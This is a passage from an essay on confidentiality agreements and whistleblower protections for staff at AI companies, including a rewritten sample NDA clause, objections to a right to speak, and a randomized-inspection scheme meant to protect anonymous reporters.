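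### One clause, rewritten

The clause below is invented, but it combines features of agreements that AI companies have used.

> Employee shall not, during or after employment, disclose any non-public information about the Company or its technology, personnel, policies or practices, or make any statement that may harm the Company's reputation. Employee shall not reveal the existence or terms of this Agreement. If Employee commits any breach, the Company may cancel Employee's equity, vested or unvested.

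A narrower version could read as follows.

> 1. You may report a suspected breach of the law, or a risk of death or serious injury to anyone, to any government body or to your own lawyer. You may include any relevant information except model weights. You do not have to tell us. Nothing in this agreement limits any other disclosure that the law protects.
> 2. You will keep these things secret: model weights, source code, unpublished training methods, security measures, business plans, unpublished test results, personal data about users or staff, and technical details that would help someone cause serious harm.
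> 3. For business plans and test results, this duty ends two years after you leave. For everything else on the list, it lasts until the information becomes public through no fault of yours.
> 4. If a test result shows a serious danger to people, you may describe the danger publicly 60 days after reporting it to our board or a government body, or at once if it is imminent. You must leave out everything else listed in paragraph 2.
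> 5. You may criticise us, and you may show this agreement to anyone.
> 6. We will not cancel equity you have earned, or stop you from selling it, because of anything you say.

The new version addresses the signer as "you" and starts with what she may do, because people who skim a contract are most likely to see the beginning. Its first paragraph lets staff report dangers that break no law, which the American trade secret immunity doesn't cover. A company that has permitted such a report in writing could hardly sue over it. Staff don't have to tell the company first, whereas OpenAI's old agreements allegedly required them to get the company's consent. Model weights are excluded because staff almost never need them to give a warning and few government offices could store them safely.

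The list in paragraph 2 replaces the phrase "relating to", under which a remark about office morale could have been a breach. Staffing, working conditions and company policies are no longer secret. The two time limits let the duty of secrecy expire for ordinary commercial information without endangering the company's rights in its most valuable secrets.

Paragraph 4 follows the letter's most radical principle but sets a period of sixty days. The letter protects staff who go public "after other processes have failed", and a company could argue for years about whether a process had failed. A company might fairly ask for the three months that EU law usually allows. Test results stay on the list of secrets because most of them have nothing to do with danger.

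The ban on criticism is gone. The company keeps its right to sue for defamation, which doesn't depend on a contract. Because people can show the agreement to anyone, one careful reader can warn other applicants. The last paragraph covers blocking share sales as well as cancelling shares, because OpenAI's old terms allowed both. The company can still sue someone who leaks its source code, but it would have to prove its case instead of withholding that person's shares.

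Even with the rewritten clause, people will disagree about which dangers are "serious" or "imminent", and no employer can release anyone from a promise to protect classified information.

### What a right to speak could cost

A researcher who tells a newspaper that a certain model can help beginners make a pathogen also tells criminals which model to try. Even a warning with no technical detail may reveal that a method works, and so spare a competitor or a foreign state the work of finding out. According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and others made this argument when they lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, saying the laws could expose trade secrets.

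Wilson and colleagues reply that a finding of serious risk may not be a trade secret, even when the test that produced it is. They add that few whistleblowers are known to have revealed trade secrets. That is mildly reassuring, but few whistleblowers had access to anything as easy to misuse as a frontier model.

Confidential reporting to an official body answers most of this objection if the body is competent and quick, but neither is certain. Wilson and colleagues note that the Labor Department's safety agency took nearly four years to investigate a retaliation complaint from the Boeing whistleblower John Barnett. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that AI is moving so fast that there often won't be time to wait for governments, so staff should also object loudly and sometimes quit and speak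 out. The rewritten clause is meant to satisfy both sides by sending warnings to officials first and allowing them to become public after a fixed delay.

Independent reviewers could be another outlet for staff concerns. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that outside firms regularly check whether a company follows its own safety framework, partly by interviewing staff. Employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that giving reviewers access creates a security risk, citing a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. They suggest vetting reviewers, logging every file they open and keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. The reviews would still miss dangers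 that the framework allows, and staff may censor themselves if they think the company will learn what they said.

Another objection is that staff may misjudge a risk, not know the whole business context, or simply disagree with a lawful decision, as Spider's Web notes. This is true of any whistleblower, which is why most laws, and OpenAI's own policy, require a belief to be reasonable but not necessarily correct.

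Secrecy also makes mistakes more likely, because a worried researcher can't ask an outsider whether she has misread the evidence. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders put anonymous questions to independent experts without revealing confidential information. Coworkers can't always help either. Wilson and colleagues describe Boeing employees who had each seen separate safety hazards but didn't know about one another, so none could give a full account. Restricting projects to small groups could have the same effect at an AI lab.

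The most serious objection to a right to speak is that companies may respond by telling their staff less. Joshua Achiam, then a research scientist at OpenAI, wrote when the letter appeared that safety work needs "a basic foundation of trust" that colleagues will keep confidences. He called the letter "a massive crack in that foundation". If managers show alarming results to five people instead of 50, fewer people will be able to spot a mistake or object to a release, and hardly anyone will know enough to use the right to speak.

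TIME answered that Achiam's argument depends partly on the company's leaders behaving responsibly. Companies already restrict information heavily, and OpenAI did so while its staff were under strict secrecy agreements. Nobody has measured how much more companies would restrict it if staff had a right to speak. The risk is probably smallest if protected warnings go to officials, since managers have less to fear from a confidential report than from press coverage. Companies could also promise in advance to share safety findings with staff. One good use of an NDA would be to let employees see lightly redacted review reports, as Homewood and colleagues suggest.

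### Reporting with plausible deniability

An official body can keep a whistleblower's name secret and still expose them by acting on the report. If inspectors arrive a week after five people saw an alarming test result, the company knows whom to suspect. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (Richter and Kusner, 2026) proposes choosing inspections partly at random, so that a visit no longer proves that anyone complained.

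In Richter and Kusner's model, a trusted auditor receives confidential reports and repeatedly chooses one company to inspect. The companies see only who gets inspected. The auditor guarantees that adding or removing any single report changes the probability of any pattern of inspections by at most δ, a small number. They prove that watching the inspections then adds at most δ/2 to a company's chance of correctly guessing whether a particular report exists. If δ is 0.1 and the company began with even odds, its chance of being right is at most 55%.

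The simplest method, in which the auditor sometimes ignores the reports and chooses at random, is nearly useless. With two companies and δ at 0.1, the auditor would have to choose at random at least 80% of the time. However many reports came in, it would inspect the company with more reports at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Richter and Kusner instead keep a running count of reports about each company, add random noise to the counts and inspect the company with the highest noisy total. After an inspection, that company's count starts again from zero. When there are two companies, the chance of picking the wrong one at the first inspection is

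Φ(−√2 · κ · Δ / M).

Here Δ is the lead in reports, and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. κ depends on δ and is about 0.126 when δ is 0.1. M grows slowly with the number of planned inspections and is about 1.36 for 12 inspections. With these values, the auditor picks the right company 65% of the time when the lead is three reports and 90% when it is ten.

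With a lead of one report, the figure is only 55%. That is unavoidable, because the company can barely detect a report that barely changes the auditor's behaviour. The scheme therefore suits problems that many people notice and report. It would be a poor way to handle a warning from a single tester who has seen a model help with a weapon, since that warning ought to trigger an inspection at once.

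The method also assumes that the auditor is trustworthy and has the power to inspect companies that nobody has complained about. The protection weakens with repeated use, so someone who files three reports could give the company an advantage of up to 15 percentage points instead of five. Richter and Kusner tested the method only in simulations, and warn that it doesn't protect against leaked access logs, inspections that are too narrowly focused or retaliation based on other clues. Such clues may be plentiful at AI companies, where policies encourage staff to raise safety concerns in meetings first, so whoever argued hardest against a release will be the first suspect whatever the inspectors do.

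### Whether consent can be free

Critics could accept all these measures and still argue that informing a researcher does not make her free. An Anthropic engineer on the reported median pay receives roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year in equity. Coxon left before any of his Anthropic equity vested, but other researchers who quit over safety had typically worked for years and already secured theirs, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*.

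Even with a clearer contract, leaving can also damage a career or jeopardize a researcher's right to stay in the country. DeepMind has used noncompetes that keep some senior researchers out of the industry for up to a year on full pay, as TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports. Employees on work visas may have to leave the country if they lose their jobs.

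Needing a salary does not by itself invalidate consent, or nobody who needs one could consent to anything. Leading AI researchers have more choice of employer than almost any other workers, and most of them would probably agree to protect model weights whatever their finances. Financial pressure matters more when researchers promise to keep quiet about a danger, because their silence can harm other people.

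A researcher may not feel free to refuse an NDA, which is a good reason to limit what anyone can sign away. Federal rules already stop companies from using an NDA to block a report to the SEC, even if the employee signed it willingly. If the law did the same for reports of serious danger, it would matter much less whether the researcher had felt free to refuse. Companies could reduce the pressure further by promising to pay out unvested equity to anyone a court finds they punished for a protected report.

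The damage to her career is harder to repair, because other labs can always find a reason not to hire someone who has publicly criticised her last employer.
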